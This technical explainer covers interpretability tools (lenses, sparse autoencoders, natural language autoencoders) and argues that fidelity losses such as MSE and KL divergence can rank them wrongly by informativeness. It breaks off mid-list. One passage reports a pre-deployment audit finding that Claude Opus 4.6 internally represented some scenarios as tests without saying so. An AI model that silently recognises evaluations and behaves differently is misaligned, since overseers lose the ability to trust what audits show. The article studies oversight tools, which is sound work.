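# Why fidelity losses can misrank interpretability tools by how informative they are

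## Interpretability tools and the losses used to score them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude works internally on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into ranked words, labeled components or plain prose. They often compare tools using a fidelity loss, which measures how closely a tool's output reproduces the original numbers, or the model's prediction, averaged over many inputs. A tool whose readers learn little from it can score better on a fidelity loss than one whose readers learn more.

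### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, without the rescaling steps, as

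$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its output. An activation is the stream's vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

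One test item in the Alignment Forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* is the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", whose answer is "red". The natural way to reach the answer is to identify the planet as Mars and then recall its color. Mars is an intermediate concept because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model works in these two steps, some activation must carry Mars, because the residual stream is the only channel between layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes this argument for multi-step computation in general. It adds that the model probably stores such a step as a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

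According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an activation in the stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and encodes the prediction at the last. In between, it holds a mixture. The paper's examples of what models encode range from the current word's part of speech or a line's length in characters to people, places and the circumstances of a conversation. An activation from the planet prompt may therefore encode Mars along with much that is unrelated to planets.

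### What the tools take in and put out

A lens takes in one activation and puts out a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. It replaces all the remaining layers with a single fixed map and then applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The logit lens leaves the activation unchanged, so $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens applies a linear map and a constant offset, which researchers train at each layer to make the resulting token probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives to compute $J_\ell$. They measure how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ shifts the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, then average the effect over positions and a thousand prompts.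 Applying a lens to the planet prompt produces a short list of words for each layer and position, which a researcher can check for "Mars".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation and puts out a short list of dictionary entries, called latents, each with a strength. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of evaluations for these tools, give the basic form, here with $z$ for the latent strengths:

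$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but most of its entries are zero on any input. Each nonzero entry is an active latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. Training minimizes $\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Some later designs fix the number of active latents directly. In either case, researchers report the average number of active latents per input as L0. The latents have no names, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description such as "planets". The training loss does not depend on these descriptions.

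A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces a vector. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring this vector closer to the original activation, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. For the planet prompt, the verbalizer would write a few paragraphs, perhaps about astronomy questions and the likely next word. Free text can contain specific false claims, called confabulations.

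### Four ways to measure fidelity

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2\right]$$

A perfect score is 0, which means the tool has reproduced every number in every activation. Any other score depends on the scale of the activations, which papers handle differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1 before they compute the error. During training, *SharedSAE* (2026), a method that fits one dictionary to several language models, divides each squared error by the squared length of the activation.

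The fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts the error on a common scale by comparing it with the error of a trivial tool that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2\right]}$$

FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a tool that always predicts the mean. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and a tool's MSE is 3, its FVE is 0.7. Some papers report the remainder, here 0.3, as the fraction of variance unexplained, including *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a transformer trained on disease histories. Although a higher FVE is better, FVE ranks tools on the same activations exactly as MSE does, and the term "fidelity loss" covers both.

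Spliced cross-entropy measures the effect of the reconstruction on the model's behavior. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with $\hat{h}$, let the remaining layers finish, and record the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\hat{h}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_{t+1}\mid h \leftarrow \hat{h})\right], \qquad \Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\hat{h}} - \mathrm{CE}_{h}$$

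A perfect reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, so $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is 0. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 with the real activation and 0.4 with the reconstruction. Its loss on that token rises from about 0.22 to about 0.92. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this rise as its main measure of fidelity and FVE as a secondary one, on the grounds that FVE doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the rest of the computation. Many authors also rescale the rise relative to the loss when the activation is removed entirely.

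KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p$ for the model's own next-token probabilities and $q$ for those the tool yields,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A perfect score is 0, which means that the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "red" 0.8 and "orange" 0.2, and a lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. For a lens, $q$ is the lens's own output. *TRAIL-UKB* applies the same formula to a splice, with $q$ as the model's prediction after an SAE reconstruction has replaced the activation. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the one token that the text happens to contain, whereas KL divergence compares the two predictions across the whole vocabulary.

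### Fidelity, readability and informativeness

All four formulas measure fidelity, or closeness to an original. Readability, a separate property, is whether a person can follow the output. An output is informative to the extent that its reader can answer questions about the model's internal state that they could not answer without it.

The last clause of that definition matters because a reader usually already has the prompt and the model's reply. Anyone who knows the order of the planets can supply "Mars" from the prompt alone, but the prompt doesn't show whether the model itself computes Mars on the way to "red", or at which layer. The review of Gurnee and colleagues' work describes an alternative for a similar question, about the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with the request for a capital city and arrive at Paris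 without treating France as a separate step. The reviewer considers this unlikely, given experiments that altered the activations. An informative output helps to settle whether a model computes intermediate steps like these.

Some tools have shown little or no clear advantage over reading the transcript alone. Barez and colleagues cite one group's finding that AI agents with activation-reading tools predicted a model's behavior in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcript. Another group found that standard benchmarks for verbal descriptions of activations can be solved without access to the activations. A commenter on the review tested whether the Jacobian lens could detect when a model followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, against 0.690 for a word-count baseline, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in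 advance.

A tool can have perfect fidelity without being informative. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each its own dictionary entry, but the single active latent would only identify which activation it was. In some early NLA runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions degenerate into garbled text even as FVE went up. A description can also be readable but false, as a fluent paragraph about the color of Jupiter would be. The single word "Mars" could be true and useful, but nobody could rebuild a whole activation from it, since most of the vector encodes other things.

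A loss misranks two tools when it scores the less informative one as better. Suppose one tool, applied to a middle layer on the planet prompt, outputs "red" and another outputs "Mars". "Red" agrees with the model's prediction and so has a low KL divergence, but a reader could have seen it by letting the model finish the sentence. "Mars" has a high divergence, yet if it is right, it reveals a step that the model's reply does not show. Averaging over inputs can also cause misranking, because an output that blends several possibilities can have a smaller expected error than one that names a single possibility and is sometimes wrong.

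### Why the ranking matters and how fidelity became the default

For tuned lenses, SAEs and NLAs, a fidelity loss is part of the training objective, so it shapes the tool before any comparison with other tools. Researchers then often use it to judge whether a new design is an improvement. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) is a typical example. It compares a new design with existing SAEs on eight combinations of model and SAE. Its main results are a lower reconstruction error in all eight at a matched L0, and a smaller rise in spliced cross-entropy in six, with ties in the other two. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes how researchers justify each new activation function or penalty by a small gain in a proxy score, and later work builds on the design that scored best. If the proxy is poor, the field puts effort into changes that don't improve the tools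 and overlooks some that would.

The tools also inform decisions about which models are safe to release. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before deployment and found signs that the model represented some scenarios as tests, although its replies never mentioned this. An auditor needs true statements about the model. A description that is vague, or specific but false, can mislead an investigation regardless of its FVE.

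Researchers settled on fidelity largely because a model's internal features have no labels. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason SAE training relies on sparsity and reconstruction. Fidelity losses need no labels because they use the original activation or prediction as the reference. They also take little compute and need no human judge. MSE requires only stored activations and their reconstructions, and spliced cross-entropy requires one more pass through the model. Gradient descent can minimize either one directly.

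Fidelity losses are also consistent across training runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random starting points each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics separated the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best from each starting point. A researcher choosing between two similar SAEs therefore has a practical reason to trust MSE over scores that seem closer to the goal.

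Reconstruction is still relevant to that goal, because a tool that reproduces an activation badly has left part of it out. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing reconstruction at a given sparsity yields interpretable latents, but they call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. Adding a test of repeatability would not make it sufficient, since, as Chanin points out, any arbitrary function of the latents would pass if it gave the same value every time.

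## Why average error favors averaged outputs

SAEs and NLAs reconstruct an activation from a compressed version of it, and many activations could have produced the same latents or text. The reconstruction with the lowest MSE is the average of these activations, weighted by their probability, even if no real activation resembles that average.

### The conditional mean minimizes squared error

Let $k$ stand for the information that a tool has kept about an activation $h$. The conditional mean, $m = \mathbb{E}[h \mid k]$, is the average of $h$ over everything still possible given $k$. To compare it with any other output $a$, write $h-a$ as $(h-m)+(m-a)$ and expand the square:

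$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-a\|^2 \mid k\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-m\|^2 \mid k\right] + 2\,(m-a)^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[h-m \mid k\right] + \|m-a\|^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term doesn't depend on $a$, and the last term is zero only at $a = m$, so the expected error is smallest there. Averaging this minimum error over all values of $k$ gives the lowest MSE that any tool with this information can reach, $D^* = \mathbb{E}[\|h-m\|^2]$.

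Other losses favor other summaries of the same possibilities. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that absolute error favors the median. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) derives the mean from squared error and the single most probable value from a loss that counts every miss equally.

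Now suppose the tool picks one of the remaining possibilities at random, in proportion to its probability. Call this sample $h'$. It has the same distribution as $h$ given $k$ and is independent of it, so it lies as far from $m$ on average as $h$ does. Putting $h'$ in place of $a$ in the formula above gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-h'\|^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-m\|^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\|m-h'\|^2\right] = 2D^*$$

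A sample has exactly twice the MSE of the mean, even though the sample is always a possible activation and the mean may not be. Averaging several samples narrows the gap. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) includes a proof that the average of $n$ independent samples has an MSE of $\frac{n+1}{n}D^*$, where $D^*$ is the MSE of the mean. That is $2D^*$ for one sample, $1.2D^*$ for five and $1.05D^*$ for twenty.

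### A tool with no information can have the lower error

Suppose that, across a set of prompts about planets, one component of the activation is +1 when the model has identified Mars and −1 when it has identified Jupiter. Each happens half the time. Tool A outputs 0 for every prompt, so its squared error is always 1 and its MSE is 1. Since the output never changes, a reader cannot learn from it which planet the model has identified.

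Tool B outputs either +1 or −1 and is right 70% of the time. Its squared error is 0 when it is right and $2^2 = 4$ when it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_B = 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$$

Mutual information measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about a hidden value. Its unit here is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a tool that is right with probability $p$ on this problem, it is

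$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Tool A conveys zero bits and tool B only about 0.12, but a reader who follows B identifies 70 planets in 100, compared with 50 for a reader who has only A. MSE still ranks A first, and on the FVE scale A scores 0 and B scores −0.2. This misranking occurs even when the error is measured correctly.

At accuracy $p$, B's MSE is $4(1-p)$, which is below 1 only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. A version of B that is right 74% of the time conveys about 0.17 bits, yet it has a higher MSE than a tool that always outputs zero, which conveys no information. This is because a wrong sign is twice as far from the truth as zero is, so its squared error is four times as large.

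Log loss, the negative log probability of the true answer that cross-entropy averages, produces the same kind of reversal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Let A state a probability of 50% for each planet every time, which costs $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A constant prediction is also within reach of real tools, such as a tuned lens with its learned offset. Let B name a planet with 95% confidence while still being right only 70% of the time:

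$$-0.7\ln 0.95 - 0.3\ln 0.05 \approx 0.04 + 0.90 \approx 0.93$$

Nearly all of B's loss comes from the 30% of cases in which it gave the true planet a probability of 5%. With the same accuracy, B would have a higher loss than the constant at any stated confidence above about 86%.

### Recalibrating the output

Both of B's bad scores come from overconfidence. When B outputs +1, the hidden value is +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, so its average is 0.4. Multiplying all of B's outputs by 0.4 makes the error 0.6 in the right cases and 1.4 in the wrong ones:

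$$0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 1.4^2 = 0.84$$

B now beats A's score of 1, but it conveys exactly the same information as before, because anyone can turn ±0.4 back into ±1. The recalibrated MSE at accuracy $p$ is $1-(2p-1)^2$, which is below 1 for every accuracy except 50%. Under log loss, the equivalent fix is for B to state a probability of 70% instead of 95%. This lowers its loss to 0.61 nats, which is 0.08 nats better than the constant. That advantage is 0.12 bits, which equals the mutual information computed above.

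Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the scaling factor for a general imperfect prediction. If the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prediction has mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the target, then

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

For a fixed positive correlation, the average squared error is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. B's raw output has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, so multiplying it by 0.4 minimizes the error. Training any tool on squared error pushes it to shrink its output in this way wherever it is uncertain.

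Statisticians separate the part of a score that reflects information from the part that reflects scaling. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) relates its own method to a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973. In the notation of Biegert and colleagues,

$$\text{average score} = \mathrm{UNC} - \mathrm{DSC} + \mathrm{MCB}$$

UNC, the uncertainty, is the score of a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. DSC, the discrimination, is how much the tool improves on that constant after recalibration. MCB, the miscalibration, is how much recalibration would reduce the tool's error. For tool A the terms are 1, 0 and 0. For tool B they are 1, 0.16 and 0.36, which gives $1 - 0.16 + 0.36 = 1.2$. MSE ranks B second only because B's miscalibration exceeds its discrimination. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) applies the same split to probability forecasts under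 any proper scoring rule, such as log loss. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

One remedy is to recalibrate every tool in the same way before scoring it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for weather models. The method converts each model's single-valued forecasts into probability distributions with one fixed statistical procedure, which preserves only the order of the forecasts, and then scores the distributions. In a simulation, four forecasters had the same underlying information, but each reported a different summary of it, such as the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. Their root mean squared errors ranged from 7.58 for the mean to 12.46 for the 90th percentile. After recalibration, the distributions for all four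 had the same score, 3.52.

This remedy hides miscalibration, which can be a real fault. A reader who doesn't know that B is right only 70% of the time will trust it too much. For this reason, Biegert and colleagues describe the recalibrated score as a measure of potential skill, meaning what a reader could learn from a tool after studying its track record.

Recalibration under squared error can also erase information, because squared error reflects only information that changes the conditional mean. Suppose the hidden value is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, and a tool can detect whether the value is zero but not its sign. The conditional mean is 0 in both cases. A tool that always outputs this mean has an MSE of 0.5 and conveys no information. A tool that outputs 0 for a zero and +1 for anything else has an MSE of 1 but conveys one bit. Recalibrating the second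 tool replaces +1 with the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, so both tools then have an MSE of 0.5. Log loss over all three values avoids this problem, because a calibrated forecast would assign different probabilities when the tool detects a zero than when it detects a nonzero value.

### Sharp outputs are not always more informative

A specific output does not always convey more than a blurred one, as sampling shows. Tool B is right 70% of the time because it always chooses the likelier planet. If a tool instead used the same evidence to draw a planet at random with odds of 70 to 30, the draw would match the truth with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The draw looks as definite as B's output, but some of the variation in it is pure chance, and a reader can't tell which part.

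| Output | MSE | Information about the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (tool A) | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Likelier sign, ±1 (tool B) | 1.20 | 0.12 bits |
| Likelier sign, ±0.4 (B recalibrated) | 0.84 | 0.12 bits |
| Random draw at 70 to 30 odds | 1.68 | 0.02 bits |

The random draw has twice the MSE of the recalibrated output, as the earlier result implies, and about a sixth as much information, so MSE ranks the two correctly here. Averaging makes an output less informative when it removes a distinction that the tool had detected, rather than just random noise.

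### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Researchers in image restoration have studied the conflict between low error and realistic output in detail. A restoration algorithm estimates an original image from a degraded version, such as a noisy or low-resolution one. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes two measures of its success. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between each restored image and its original. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the restored images, as a collection, follow the statistics of natural images, whether or not any of them matches its original.

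They proved that lowering the permitted distortion never improves the best attainable perceptual quality. This holds for every distortion measure, so replacing MSE with a better similarity measure can reduce the conflict but can't be relied on to remove it. One demonstration uses images made up of handwritten digits and some blank squares. Under heavy noise, the estimate with the lowest MSE was a blur that matched no digit. Choosing the most probable image avoided the blur, but as the noise increased, the result became mostly blank squares.

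Blau and Michaeli left the exact shape of the tradeoff open. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found it for MSE:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\right)^2$$

- $P$ is the permitted distance between the distribution of the outputs and the distribution of the originals. A value of 0 means that the two distributions are identical.
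- $D(P)$ is the lowest MSE that any algorithm can reach while staying within that distance.
- $D^*$ is the lowest MSE with no such limit, which the conditional mean achieves.
- $P^*$ is the distance between the distribution of conditional means and the distribution of the originals.

The distance in the formula is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared gap achievable by pairing outputs with originals. An output need not be paired with its own original. The maximum in the formula keeps the second term at zero once $P$ exceeds $P^*$, because the conditional mean then already satisfies the limit.

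The planet example fits the formula exactly. With tool B's evidence, the conditional means are ±0.4, so $D^* = 0.84$. The originals are ±1, so each mean is 0.6 from the nearest original and $P^* = 0.6$. Full realism therefore gives an MSE of $D(0) = 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.2$, the same as for B's original output. Halfway, at $P = 0.3$, the best outputs are ±0.7 and the MSE is 0.93. Freirich and colleagues show that such intermediate outputs are always a weighted average of the two extremes. They also show that random sampling often achieves realism with more error than necessary, as it does here, with an MSE of 1.68.

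Realism and informativeness are different properties. A tool with no evidence could toss a coin and output +1 or −1. Its outputs would have exactly the right distribution but convey zero bits, with an MSE of 2. The recalibrated outputs of ±0.4 never match a real value but convey 0.12 bits. The tradeoff proves that low error conflicts with realistic output. Whether low error also conflicts with informative output depends on the case.

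### Averaging in image reconstruction

Image researchers usually report peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts MSE on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. Doubling the MSE lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. Many recent systems draw random samples from the possible originals, so anyone can average several samples and see how the score changes.

*Predicting 3D Structure by Latent Posterior Sampling* (Haider and Rosenbaum, 2026) reconstructs three-dimensional objects from partial views. Haider and Rosenbaum drew 20 samples per object and compared single samples with averages of 5, 10 and 20. Averaging raised PSNR but often smoothed the result too much and hid the range of plausible shapes. In one test, the system received only a few depth measurements, which contain no color information. The samples came out in different colors, while their average had an intermediate color and a higher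 PSNR. With respect to color, that average is like tool A's constant 0, although here the samples were no more informative about color than the average was. The differences between samples did show that the color was unknown, which a viewer could not tell from the average alone.

Averaging samples can also change which of two methods has the higher PSNR, even though the underlying models stay the same. *BEACON* (2026) compares a new microscopy method with two existing ones. The new method had lower PSNR on single samples but higher PSNR when five or more samples were averaged, up to the maximum of 50. The gains for all methods tapered off after about 20 to 30 samples. The formula for averages predicts this, since at 20 samples the MSE is already within 5% of its minimum.

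Averaging can raise PSNR while worsening scores designed to follow human perception. As *DriftRec* (2022), a method for repairing compressed photographs, averaged more samples, its PSNR consistently rose, but its score on a perceptual measure based on neural network features generally worsened. Moderate averaging was still a useful compromise. With eight samples, the method had a slightly higher PSNR than a baseline trained directly for regression, and its perceptual score was still much better.

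### The double penalty in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters encountered the same problem before AI forecasting. Suppose a storm raises the reading at one location by 1. A forecast that omits the storm has a total squared error of 1. A forecast that puts the storm at the neighboring location has a squared error of 1 at each location, for a total of 2, because it misses the real storm and predicts one that doesn't occur. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the misplaced storm contains more of what a reader wants to know, but it scores worse than the forecast with no storm.

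Misplacing a feature adds the most error when the feature is small. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) approximates the error from a small misplacement as growing with the square of the feature's spatial frequency. By that estimate, a 50-kilometer displacement produces about 1,600 times as much error for a thunderstorm system as for a planet-sized wave of the same amplitude. A model trained on MSE therefore gets the lowest average error by predicting large patterns at nearly full strength and weakening small ones.

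Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of GraphCast, an AI weather model. At a scale of about 400 kilometers, the amplitude of the model's predicted variations quickly fell to match their correlation with the truth, then rose as the correlation improved. They retrained the model, replacing plain MSE, which had discouraged fine detail, with a modified loss that penalizes wrong amplitude and poor correlation separately. The finest scale at which the forecasts were realistic went from 1,250 to 160 kilometers, and predictions of tropical cyclone strength also improved.

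The double penalty also applies to reconstructions of activations. Suppose a model represents each of the eight planets as a direction of length 1, and the directions are perpendicular. If the activation contains Jupiter, a reconstruction that leaves out the planet has a squared error of 1 on this part of the vector, and a reconstruction that contains Mars instead has an error of 2. A tool that includes the right planet 40% of the time (chance would be 12.5%) and a wrong one otherwise has an average error of 1.2, which is worse than the error of 1 for a tool that always leaves the planet out.

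Weather forecasts also show how much recalibration can change a comparison. Biegert and colleagues compared HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES predicted 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 0.4 times as many. HRES missed fewer of the actual heat records than Aurora (47% compared with 73%), but more of its predicted records were false alarms (65% compared with 29%).

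When the researchers scored only the cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally came first. When they used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. Splitting the weighted score into its components showed that most of the differences came from miscalibration. The four models had broadly similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather, one of the AI models, consistently had the lowest. The researchers did not calculate the statistical uncertainty of these components, so small differences in discrimination may not be reliable.

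Recalibration does not always overturn a ranking. When Gneiting and colleagues applied their procedure to general weather forecasts, GraphCast still outperformed HRES, so its advantage there was more than a side effect of smooth outputs. Ruling out smoothness as the full explanation requires a check of this kind.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

Recalibration raises the broader question of whether any single score could rank all tools by how informative they are. The statistician David Blackwell answered the general version of this question around 1950. He compared experiments, meaning sources of signals about a hidden state, by how useful they are to someone who must make a decision.

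*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of two conditions. One condition is that a person who makes the best use of the first source does at least as well as they could with the second, whatever the decision and payoffs. The other is that the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could reproduce its signals from the first source's signals alone, adding random errors if necessary, without looking at the hidden state again.

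Among the planet tools, the random draw is a garbling of B, because flipping B's answer 30% of the time reproduces it. B's raw and recalibrated outputs are garblings of each other, so they are equally informative. Tool A is also a garbling of B, since anyone can replace B's outputs with zeros. B is therefore at least as good as A for every question about the planet, but raw MSE ranks A higher. This is a stronger objection to the loss than a difference in mutual information, because no choice of question could justify ranking A above B.

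Most pairs of tools can't be ranked so clearly. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's order as "quite demanding" and notes that it leaves many experiments unranked. Rauh and colleagues give a simple example, adapted here to the planets. Tool C always recognizes Mars but mistakes Jupiter for Mars 10% of the time. Tool D always recognizes Jupiter but mistakes Mars for Jupiter 10% of the time. Neither is a garbling of the other. If the two planets are equally likely, each tool is right 95% of the time, has an MSE of 0.2 if it outputs ±1, and conveys the same number of bits. Yet if recognizing Mars is worth two points and recognizing Jupiter one, C scores 1.45 points on average and D scores 1.40. If the payoffs are swapped, D scores higher. Similarly, two reconstructions of an activation can have equal error but preserve different facts about it.

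Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when a hidden state has two values, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A tool that is better on one and worse on the other may suit some readers and not others. Combining the two rates into a single score requires choosing how much weight to give each.

Measuring information in bits does not avoid the problem. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, the hidden state has three values. A person earns a point for correctly acting on the second or third, and the first doesn't affect the payoff. One signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and another about 0.31, but a person earns three eighths of a point on average using the first signal and half a point using the second. Much of the extra information in the richer signal concerns the value that doesn't affect the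 payoff. An interpretability tool can likewise convey a great deal about an activation's grammar or position in the text but little about the planet.

Pruss (2025) explains that each proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, and that one experiment is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every such function. Log loss and squared error each correspond to one of these functions. After recalibration, a strict win under either shows that the losing tool is not better for every question, but it doesn't establish that the winning tool is better for every question.

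A score either ranks one tool above another or ties them. Blackwell's theorem implies that for some pairs of tools, any ranking or tie is wrong for some question. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the alternative to a universal ordering, which is to fix one decision problem and measure how much each signal helps with it. For interpretability tools, this means choosing the question first, such as whether a model identified Mars before it answered "red", and then comparing how often readers of each tool's output answer it correctly.

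## Vocabulary lenses scored by KL divergence

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the KL divergence between each lens's word probabilities and the model's own next-token prediction, and how often each lens's top words included a known intermediate concept, such as Mars when the answer is "red". The tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth, and the Jacobian lens had the highest through most of the network. The order was reversed for intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens came first on all six sets of test prompts and the tuned lens came last.

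### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the final vector is the activation at layer $\ell$ plus all later updates. With $F_j$ for the update from layer $j$,

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} F_j$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero and decodes $h_\ell$ as if it were the final vector:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

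The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that the decoded predictions in GPT-2 moved fairly steadily toward the model's final prediction. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also favored some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers, while the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

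Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both faults. It applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the same decoding step:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

The matrix converts directions at layer $\ell$ into those that the last layer uses. The constant, or bias, stands in for the average of the missing updates. Together they form an affine map, one for each layer. Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix and minimizes the KL divergence from the model's final prediction $p$:

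$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\right]$$

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and was less biased toward particular tokens. The tuned lens is trained to minimize KL divergence, which gives it a built-in advantage in any ranking by that score.

### Computing the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also inserts a matrix before the decoding step, but nobody trains it to match a prediction. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final vector per unit of a very small change in coordinate $j$ of the activation. The lens uses the average of these tables over prompts, over starting positions $t$, and over target positions $t'$ at or after $t$:

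$$(J_\ell)_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial h^{(i)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(j)}_{\ell,t}}\right)$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is coordinate $i$ of a vector. The lens then decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ in the same way as the logit lens decodes $h_\ell$.

The computation has four steps:

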